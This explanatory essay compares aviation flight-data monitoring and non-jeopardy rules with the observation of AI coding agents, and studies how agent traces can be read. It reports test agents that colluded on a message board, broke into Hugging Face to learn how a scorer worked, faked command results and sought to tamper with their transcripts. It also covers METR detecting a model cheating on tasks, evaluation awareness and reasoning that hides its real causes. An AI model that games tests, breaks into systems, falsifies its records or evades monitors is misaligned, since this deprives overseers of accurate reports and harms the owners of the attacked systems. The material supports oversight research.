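METR concluded that programmers probably got more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more. Newer estimates avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but they depend on other assumptions. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Some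 of his colleagues disagree, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

Kwa assumed that code was as concise and as good as it had been before 2025. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that. Programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, even though they finished more slowly.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's Codex project. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of the days that people contributed, their output would have taken more than 24 hours to reproduce. This method accounts for the difficulty of a change as well as its length, but it relies on the models' estimates rather than measured times.

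AI probably now speeds up many programmers, since all of these later estimates point that way, but none of them establishes by how much.

### Sitting in on developers' sessions

Screen recordings miss much of what an observer on the jump seat would see. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers using a coding agent in March 2026, explains why. A developer can read code without touching the mouse, or leave the agent's window open while looking at something else. Time with that window open may overstate how closely someone monitored the agent, and time with the code open may understate how much they read. Eye tracking would help with both problems, but it would not show how well the developer checked the agent's work.

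Researchers can learn more by listening to developers. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), two researchers observed 13 developers over Zoom for 45 minutes each. The developers had 3 to 25 years of professional experience and worked on tasks they chose, using their usual tools. They explained their thinking aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them for half an hour afterwards.

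Thinking aloud captures reasons that a recording leaves out, and captures them while they are fresh, whereas British Airways telephoned captains after the flight. But it can also change the work, because a developer who has to explain why an edit is acceptable may read it more carefully than usual. The study concludes, as its title says, that professionals stay in control of their agents and do not just go along with them ("vibe"), but developers who are showing two researchers how they work have a reason to look in control.

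*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises a study in which Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers using Cursor on 33 issues. Some developers handed the agent a whole issue at once, while others split it into smaller tasks and worked through them with the agent. These approaches give a developer very different opportunities to notice a mistake, but a count of merged changes would not distinguish between them.

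Developers' accounts also help explain Anthropic's finding that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers of large commercial systems said they usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks, which one described as taking a "few dozen seconds to a minute". The telemetry could not show whether turns were short because users wanted them to be. These developers apparently wanted short turns, though they may not be typical of Claude Code's users.

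None of these studies would count as a LOSA under Klinect's definition, which requires observers to watch ordinary work. METR told programmers when they could use AI, *Beyond the Prompt* gave all its participants the same codebase, and the 13 developers on Zoom had to explain what they were doing as they worked. In a closer equivalent, an observer would sit quietly with developers on a normal working day and record what the agent got wrong and who noticed.

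### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Reading traces was most useful in the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, the flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on their six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board the agents had improvised.

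OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Someone who saw only these figures might reasonably guess that the agents were trying to steal the test answers.

The transcripts suggest a different motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the specified weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer they expected worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

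Judging by the transcripts, anyone trying to prevent a repeat would do well to examine the tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. Better protection for the answers would have achieved little, because the agents could already calculate them.

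To study motives more systematically, the investigators had a language model tag the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
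| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to show which motive mattered more. When the model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators thought these two motives were often hard to separate, and they did not have time to check the tags carefully.

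The sequence of events is better evidence than the tags. The agents had the flags before the attack and spent most of the time in between on ways to fool the scorer. Their actions fit the motive they had written down, which makes their written reasoning easier to trust.

The agents' written reasoning also made their intent easier to judge than a flight crew's is for an observer in the jump seat. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One went on to write, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part.

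### How complete the transcripts were

The investigators almost had to settle for a much less complete set of transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To test how much this set covered, the investigators took messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first they could trace only three. In a more thorough search, OpenAI later traced six of the 15 to their agents.

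OpenAI then supplied a larger set, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time, the investigators sampled 100 messages at random and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more. Other investigators could use the same check wherever agents leave traceable messages or files.

Even a complete set of transcripts can contain false entries. At least 96 of these transcripts, about 7%, included commands whose results the agents had faked. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones. Flight data analysts have to watch for faulty sensors, but they do not normally need to check whether the crew rewrote the recording during the flight.

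OpenAI also had some control over the investigation. It set the dates covered and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators took no payment and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but stood by their findings.

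### Language models as readers

People could not have read all these transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read two million tokens of English, or about 1.5 million words. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 130,000 hours, or roughly 65 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from the company. They ran 12 searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. In each search, the model read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that showed the behaviour. It explained what was happening in each entry, gave a subcategory where one applied, and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5 with a reason.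 A second agent based on the same model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a report. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

This resembles the way an airline reviews flight data, where software flags events and a pilot assesses them. The difference is that a language model did much of the assessment too, and the investigators found several kinds of error:

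- **Missed data.** For an early chart, an agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- **Invented findings.** Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- **Missed cases.** The search for faked commands overlooked those of the very agent that had started the message board.
- **False alarms.** A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
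- **Sympathy with the subject.** The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The last error is the most worrying because it biases the findings in one direction. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. A human observer can also identify with a crew, and most LOSA observers are pilots. But here the reader was the same model as about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

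The wording of a search also affected its results. The final search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had given about 50%. An airline's event counts also depend on the limits it sets, but it can state those limits as numbers, whereas what counts as "clear interest" depends on how a model interprets a sentence.

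The false alarms did little harm, since people can check ten cases in an afternoon. Missed cases are harder to find, because someone has to read transcripts the model did not flag. The investigators expected that they had missed some errors, and thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the ones they caught. They also said they could not have done the work in the time available without the model.

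To test the model, several people could independently tag the motives of, say, 20 agents and compare their tags with each other's and with the model's. People would not agree perfectly either, as American Airlines found with its observers. If the model's tags differed from people's no more often than people's tags differed from each other's, the model might be good enough for counting motives. Investigators would still need to check whether its mistakes tended in one direction, as Claude's did when it overestimated how much people were involved in agents' work.

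### A score that depended on how METR counted cheating

Interpreting an ordinary test score may also require reading traces. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same setup. It counted exploiting faults in the test and using methods the task did not allow as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

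The result depended on how METR handled these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

All three figures come from the same runs, so a scorer that checked only whether the model got the right answer would have given the highest one. A LOSA observer who recorded only that a flight landed safely would make a similar mistake. METR had to decide which successes were cheating before it could calculate either of the other figures. Any cheating it missed would count as a genuine success and raise the score, while an unusual but legitimate solution it wrongly flagged would lower the standard estimate.

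Better detection of cheating would not settle which figure to use. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. If METR discards those attempts, it has no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

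### One invented agent session, coded

Researchers have begun to ask LOSA-like questions about ordinary agent sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzes 20,574 real sessions, describes two earlier studies of this kind. One covered 6,000 sessions and found that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final version. That figure does not distinguish code that was wrong from code dropped because the user changed their mind. According to the paper, neither earlier study examined what forms the friction between developers and agents takes, where it starts or how they resolve it. LOSA worksheets cover much the same points about a crew's errors.

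This invented session shows how LOSA's categories might apply. A user at a small company asks a coding agent to leave "inactive" customers out of a monthly export. She means customers who have closed their accounts, but the agent assumes, without asking, that she means those who have not ordered for a year. It then changes code that the invoicing program also uses.

The agent runs the project's tests, and one fails because a customer with an open account would no longer receive an invoice. The agent restores the shared code and writes a separate filter for the export. In its summary, it says the export now leaves out customers with no orders in the past year. The user reads this and explains what she meant. The agent corrects the filter, and she accepts the change.

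An analyst could code this session in at least two ways, depending on who counts as the crew.

| What happened | If the crew is the agent alone | If the crew is the user and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives an ambiguous instruction | Threat | Communication error, trapped by the user |
| The agent assumes the wrong meaning | Communication error, no response | Communication error, trapped by the user |
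| The agent changes shared code | Handling error, trapped by the agent after a test fails | Handling error, trapped by the agent after a test fails |
| Total | One threat; one of two errors trapped | No threats; all three errors trapped |

A company that wants to compare two agents should probably use the first version, because under the second a careful user can make a poor agent look good. The second is better for learning whether people and agents work well together. Either is reasonable, but an analyst who switched between them could raise the reported rate of trapped errors from 50% to 100% without any change in the work.

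LOSA's categories fit parts of this session well. Its separate entries for response and outcome show that the user, not the agent, caught the misunderstanding, even though the final code is correct. The session also meets ICAO's conditions for a poor operational decision, because asking was a safer and reasonable option that the agent passed up. If the trace includes the agent's reasoning, an analyst might also learn whether the agent noticed the ambiguity and guessed, or missed it.

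Other parts of LOSA fit AI work badly. Programmers and agents often write code, run the tests and fix whatever fails, so a failed test can be a normal step in the work. If an analyst counted every failure as an error, an agent that often tested its work would look worse than one that never did. Counting only the mistakes that remain when the agent reports it has finished would miss most of the trapped errors that LOSA is designed to capture.

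The outcome can also come after the trace ends. Suppose the project had no test for invoicing and the user approved the change without reading the summary. The trace would end with a satisfied user, but some customers would receive no invoice the next month, and the company might not notice until even later. A LOSA observer stays until the aircraft has parked, but an analyst reading this trace would have to leave the outcome blank or connect the trace to the company's later records.

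The categories fit worst when many agents work together, as they did on the message board. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent found that it had access to someone's email credentials and asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first apparently accepted the veto. If an analyst applied LOSA's rules and treated all the agents as one crew, this would be a model of good teamwork, because one member objected to a risky proposal and the other listened. But the agents were in the middle of a break-in. LOSA observers can take a crew's purpose for granted because pilots and their airline both want the flight to land safely. An analyst classifying agents' work would first have to establish whether they were doing the job they had been given.

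## What happens when the record has consequences for those recorded

Non-jeopardy is the rule that nobody will use a recording or an observation to punish the person it concerns. FOQA and LOSA both rely on it. LOSA needs it so that crews fly as they normally would while being observed. A FOQA recorder captures a hard landing whether or not the pilot cooperates, but the airline still needs its pilots to accept the programme and to explain honestly what the data cannot show.

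### What airlines and pilots feared

In 1997 GAO interviewed the ten largest American passenger airlines and their pilots' unions. All of them wanted better protection for flight data, and GAO found that they had three fears.

Airlines and pilots feared that the FAA would use the flight data in enforcement cases, and pilots also feared that their own managers would use it to discipline them. Another concern was publicity, because journalists can request documents from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Airlines had limited this risk by giving the FAA no flight data. FAA staff could look at overall trends, but only on the airline's premises.

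The third was litigation. People who sue an airline after an accident can demand relevant documents from it, a process called discovery. A monitoring programme creates many such documents, and some will show aircraft outside the airline's own limits. GAO found no case of anyone demanding FOQA data, but American airlines had only just begun to collect it.

An airline can promise not to discipline its pilots, but it cannot promise what a regulator, a newspaper or a judge will do with the record, so the fear of each needed a separate remedy.

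### What airlines promised their pilots

Airlines and unions have had agreements on flight data since the late 1950s, when crash recorders became compulsory. In a typical American agreement of the 1990s, the airline promised to remove anything that identified the crew, usually within seven days, and not to use the data for discipline.

Under British Airways' agreement, as Holtom described it, the airline could not discipline a pilot, or even open a disciplinary hearing, based on recorder data "alone". That wording let the airline act if it also had other evidence, such as a written report. If it opened an internal investigation, it had to give the union the data immediately.

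The airline tracked the number and severity of each pilot's events under a code, and the union held the key to the codes. A union representative who flew the same type of aircraft made any call to the crew. One manager could also identify a flight, so the union may not have had complete control.

Pilots who flew badly still faced consequences. If a pilot's events raised concern, the union told him so, and he received training if he needed it. Holtom considered this pressure from fellow professionals powerful. The union could not dismiss him, which presumably made it easier for him to be honest. Pilots at airlines without monitoring often worried that the data would contradict their account of an event, but Holtom said that the data nearly always supported the pilot's account.

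LOSA also protects crews through a signed agreement and the right to refuse an observer, but its anonymity protects them more. An airline that runs a LOSA never receives the crews' names, whereas British Airways had to keep a promise about information it held. Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over anything seen in more than 2,200 LOSA flights. They might not have heard of every case, and even if they had and the count was zero, the true rate could still be about one in 730 flights. But if discipline were common, pilots would probably have complained to LOSA's developers.

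### What American law added

In a 1995 letter, the FAA promised not to use FOQA data for enforcement, but turning that promise into a regulation took more than six years. FAA lawyers concluded that the agency could not lawfully promise to ignore data showing that an aircraft was unfit to fly or that a pilot was unqualified. Pilots' representatives replied that an FAA regulation already kept cockpit voice recordings out of such cases, without exceptions.

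Congress settled part of the argument in 2000 by telling the FAA to propose protection for everything except criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's first draft offered less protection, ruling out "punitive" enforcement but keeping the right to use the data for "remedial" enforcement. Airlines and unions objected that this "utterly destroys the spirit, intent, and operational effectiveness of any FOQA program". The agency dropped the distinction and gave its reasons in its final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001).

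Under the rule, an airline submits a plan for approval, sends the FAA summary statistics and reports any corrective action it takes. In return, the FAA does not use data from the programme against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines may run a programme without approval, but they do not get this protection, as the FAA explained in later guidance. If an airline ignores a hazard that its data reveal, the FAA can withdraw approval, but the airline loses protection only for data it collects afterwards.

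The FAA kept the right to act on the same conduct if it learned of it in another way. It expected to use airlines' statistics to decide where to send inspectors, and to take enforcement action on what they saw. If the statistics showed many steep descents at one airport, for example, an inspector could go there and watch. The pilots the inspector observed would not be protected just because the FAA had first noticed the problem in FOQA data.

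Congress dealt with publicity separately in 1996, when it barred the FAA from releasing safety information that people had given it voluntarily if the head of the agency found that release would discourage them from giving more. The FAA did not formally apply this protection to flight data until April 2003, in its *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information as Protected*. In 2012 Congress added a direct ban on disclosure, which now explicitly covers both FOQA and LOSA. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, the FAA may still release information once nobody can identify its source, and the NTSB keeps its power to investigate accidents. Later amendments extended the ban to some information that airlines have to submit, so protection no longer depends entirely on volunteering.

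| Fear | Main protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline by the airline | Agreement with the union | Action based on other evidence |
| Enforcement by the FAA | Rule of 2001 | Criminal or deliberate acts, other sources, unapproved programmes |
| Publicity | Laws of 1996 and 2012 | Information that no longer identifies its source |
| Litigation | Court orders, case by case | No guarantee that a court will refuse disclosure |

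Other countries start from the non-punitive standard that ICAO set for flight data programmes. ICAO's rules on accident records allow uses beyond the investigation only if the judicial authorities decide that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones. Its clause on flight data gives courts no such test. Nine years after ICAO's paper, Flight Safety Foundation's *Shaping Safeguards* (2012) still described an urgent need for "advance arrangements" with judges and prosecutors.

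### Two courts and two answers

Two American courts have considered to what extent airlines can withhold voluntary safety records from people who sue them. Airlines followed both cases closely because the records, though not FOQA data, were similar to it.

The first case followed the crash of a USAir flight at Charlotte, North Carolina, in July 1994. USAir argued that its internal safety documents were a form of critical self-analysis, which some courts protect from disclosure. To get that protection, it had to show, among other things, that it and other airlines would produce fewer such documents if courts could order their release. The judge rejected the argument, reasoning that airlines would keep auditing themselves anyway because they compete on safety and are closely regulated. He ordered USAir to hand over the documents, but limited their use to the lawsuit and required everyone who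 saw them to sign an undertaking.

The second case followed the crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The records were reports that pilots had made under a confidential programme the airline ran with the FAA and the pilots' union. The court rejected the same argument about self-analysis, because the airline had shared the reports with outsiders. But it created a limited protection for them, finding "a genuine risk of meaningful and irreparable chill" if it forced their release. The plaintiffs could still have obtained the reports by showing a strong enough need, but they did not show one.

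The two decisions can be reconciled because they concern different people. An airline has its own reasons to audit its operations, while a pilot who admits a mistake that nobody else noticed can easily keep quiet next time. FOQA falls between the two because a pilot cannot withhold the recording of a flight, but a union can refuse to sign the agreement the programme requires. Both judges were also predicting how disclosure would affect reporting, and GAO described no evidence in either case of its actual effect.

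### Cockpit conversations and Indian pilots

The sharpest American dispute was over the use of cockpit voice recordings. In February 2010 the NTSB completed its investigation of Colgan Air flight 3407, which had crashed near Buffalo, New York, a year earlier and killed 50 people. The voice recorder had captured the pilots chatting during the descent, when rules forbid conversation unrelated to the flight. The NTSB proposed that airlines routinely analyse voice recordings along with their other safety data.

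Such recordings would supply much of what flight data lack, including who noticed a problem and what they said about it. Pilots' unions objected that the recorders were there to explain accidents, and that airlines would be tempted to use them to monitor and discipline crews. They had a safety argument as well as a privacy one. A first officer who knows that managers may listen might hesitate to voice a half-formed doubt that the captain needs to hear. The NTSB was right that the recordings would be informative, but the same detail makes them more dangerous to the people recorded, because an hour of conversation may reveal far more about a pilot's character than a descent rate does.

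Pilots in India have complained that their regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), punishes them without hearing their side. In 50SKYSHADES's *62 pilots grounded in 6 months for violating air safety norms*, one pilot said that crews sometimes have good reason to deviate from a required descent speed, but that the DGCA acts without asking for the reason. British Airways telephoned captains to learn such reasons. A ministry source attributed the rise in suspensions in India to more flights and stricter enforcement.

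The Week's *DGCA takes action against senior Akasa Air pilot for lapses* (2025) reports a later case, in which the DGCA withdrew a captain's approval to train other pilots because of a hard landing in March 2024. The DGCA had found the landing in an audit of the airline seven months later. Flight data monitoring routinely detects hard landings, so the auditors may have found this one in flight data, but they could also have found it in a maintenance record or a pilot's report. Neither Indian case proves that the regulator punished someone on the basis of monitoring data, but both show why pilots might suspect it, and suspicion alone may make them less candid.

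An article from UKFSC, a British flight safety body, describes systems for collecting safety data as "without exception, confidential and non-punitive". Airlines are supposed to run them that way, but a pilot has to consider how a particular regulator or court will behave after a bad landing.

### The case for accountability

Protection can harm people outside the cockpit. Bereaved families may need an airline's records to find out whether it knew about a hazard. Passengers also have an interest in keeping unqualified pilots from flying, however the airline learns that they are unqualified. The compromise in the Charlotte case seems reasonable, since the families' lawyers got the documents but the public did not.

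Nearly everyone accepts that protection should not cover deliberate violations. A pilot who makes an honest mistake will probably try not to repeat it even without the threat of punishment, but one who breaks a rule because it suits him may need that threat. Airlines and unions asked for this exception in the 2001 rule.

The exception is hard to apply to flight data, however, because a recorder doesn't capture intent. The Bedford crew's missed control checks look deliberate, but a habit they had stopped noticing would produce the same data. To prove they acted deliberately, the FAA would have needed other evidence, such as the crew's own words. The exception therefore gives pilots a reason to be careful about what they tell the union representative who calls them.

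ICAO also distinguishes between punishing a pilot and correcting a risk. According to an edition of its safety management manual on the website Uniting Aviation, an authority may restrict someone's privileges until it has dealt with a hazard, and this does not count as punishment. The distinction is sensible, because an airline should not keep a pilot flying who cannot land safely. But the pilot may not feel the difference. Even if the DGCA described its action against the Akasa captain as protective, he would still have lost his training role "till further orders".

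### How AI models behave when they recognise a test

An AI model has no job to lose, so nobody needs to reassure it before reading its traces. But developers use records of a model's work to train it, and training changes what it does and what it writes. A record can therefore affect later records even if the model isn't afraid.

The first sign of trouble is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that expressions of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. These figures depend on what the model writes, so they miss any cases in which it recognised a test but did not say so. A high figure does not necessarily mean that the model is behaving badly, because many tests are artificial and any capable reader would notice.

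A model's awareness of being tested matters if it changes how the model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from the same two organisations, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

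ICAO suspected that pilots behave differently on line checks, and there is the same suspicion about AI models in tests. AI researchers can investigate it more easily, because they can run one task many times and change only the signs that it is a test.

Newer results suggest that the problem has grown. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early testing that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

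The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised a test, and many also took an interest in tampering with their transcripts. They expected a scorer to read the transcripts, though it was apparently never switched on. That expectation alone made the record less reliable, which is what LOSA's developers had feared would happen with pilots.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude broke into real systems, and in most of the runs it recognised only later that the target was real. A model that behaves well when it thinks a situation is real and badly when it thinks it is a test is safe only if it can always tell the two apart.

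### Whether the written reasoning is true

An AI trace often includes a chain of thought, which seems to offer what the NTSB wanted from voice recordings. Its value depends on whether it reflects the AI's real reasons for acting.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, so someone who relied on the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

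These models are now old, and the test may be harsher than ordinary work, because a model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model has to work through harder tasks in writing, which makes it difficult to keep its intentions out of the text. If so, the reasoning behind a long attack on another company's computers should reveal more than the reasoning behind a quiz answer. The Hugging Face transcripts fit this, since the agents' actions matched the motives they had written down.

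Reasoning can also mislead without any attempt to deceive. A pilot's explanation of an error may be a rationalisation, and so may a model's written reasoning. The best check in both cases is to compare the explanation with what happened. This is easier with an AI model, because an analyst can remove the supposed reason, run the task again and see whether the action changes.

### The rule on graders

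During training, automated graders score a model's work, and the scores determine how the model changes. OpenAI said in September 2026 that these graders do not see the chain of thought. It also said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that month, had become harder to monitor.

Penalising a model in training for what a monitor finds in its reasoning can teach it to leave out the evidence while continuing the behaviour. The rule on graders is meant to avoid this, and is the closest equivalent in AI to British Airways' agreement with its pilots. Both keep the most revealing part of the record from whoever decides the consequences, so that it remains informative.

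The two protections work differently. British Airways' agreement was useful only if pilots believed it, which is why the union held the key. The rule on graders would work even if the model were never told about it, because it limits what can influence training. Telling a model that nobody will penalise its reasoning achieves little if the graders still penalise it.

The rule also has gaps. Graders still see the model's answers and actions, and because the same model writes the reasoning, rewarding the answers and actions may gradually change the reasoning too. If OpenAI kept to the rule throughout Astra's training, something else must have made its reasoning harder to monitor. Developers could also break the rule indirectly. If staff read the reasoning of several versions of a model and release the one whose reasoning looks best to them, the company has selected for good-looking reasoning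 even though no grader saw it. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of all this, whereas a British Airways pilot could ask his union.

### Whom an AI record exposes

While a flight recording mainly exposes the crew and the airline, a trace of an AI agent's work can expose four parties that need different protection.

| Party | What the record may reveal | Possible consequence | Closest aviation equivalent |
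|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Cheating, deception, poor judgement | Retraining or withdrawal | None |
| User | Private questions, business secrets | Embarrassment, legal trouble | Passenger |
| Supervising employee | Careless approvals, slow work | Discipline or dismissal | Pilot |
| Developer | Known faults, late warnings | Lawsuits, penalties | Airline |

The supervising employee has the strongest claim to non-jeopardy, because they can lose their job and can change what the record contains. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment. If managers disciplined engineers for silent approvals, the engineers could add a few words to each one without reading any more code, so the measure would improve while managers knew less than before. Unlike pilots, employees can also avoid the record by using a private account. An employer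 that wants to learn from these traces would do well to copy British Airways and have someone the staff trust make any enquiries. It could still exclude deliberate misconduct from protection, such as approving code that an engineer knew to be dangerous.

Users mainly need privacy, since most of them are not doing a job that the developer wants to improve. Removing names helps, but courts can still order their conversations disclosed. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other publishers suing it over copyright. As in the Charlotte case, the court tried to limit the harm while still requiring disclosure. But USAir was defending its own documents, and almost none of these users had anything to do with the dispute.

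Developers have a weaker claim to protection. The judge in the Charlotte case thought that airlines would audit themselves whether or not courts protected the results, and a company whose agents might break into other people's systems has similar reasons to do so. A developer may still search its records less thoroughly if everything it finds can be used against it. The FAA protected airlines only if they reported and fixed problems, and it did not let them keep quiet about harm to others. Non-jeopardy would therefore not excuse OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian agency about the Medicare breach.

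The comparison with pilots is weakest for the model itself. An airline withholds punishment partly out of fairness and partly because it trusts pilots to want a safe landing. Neither reason applies to a model in the same way. Developers can correct a model's actions without a hearing, and they would be reckless not to. Only its reasoning needs protection from graders, so that it remains useful evidence for people.

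In aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose loses protection. This exception would also have the wrong effect if developers applied it to a model's reasoning, because they would penalise the passages where the model wrote that it was about to break a rule. Investigators most need to see those passages, as they did after the Hugging Face attack.
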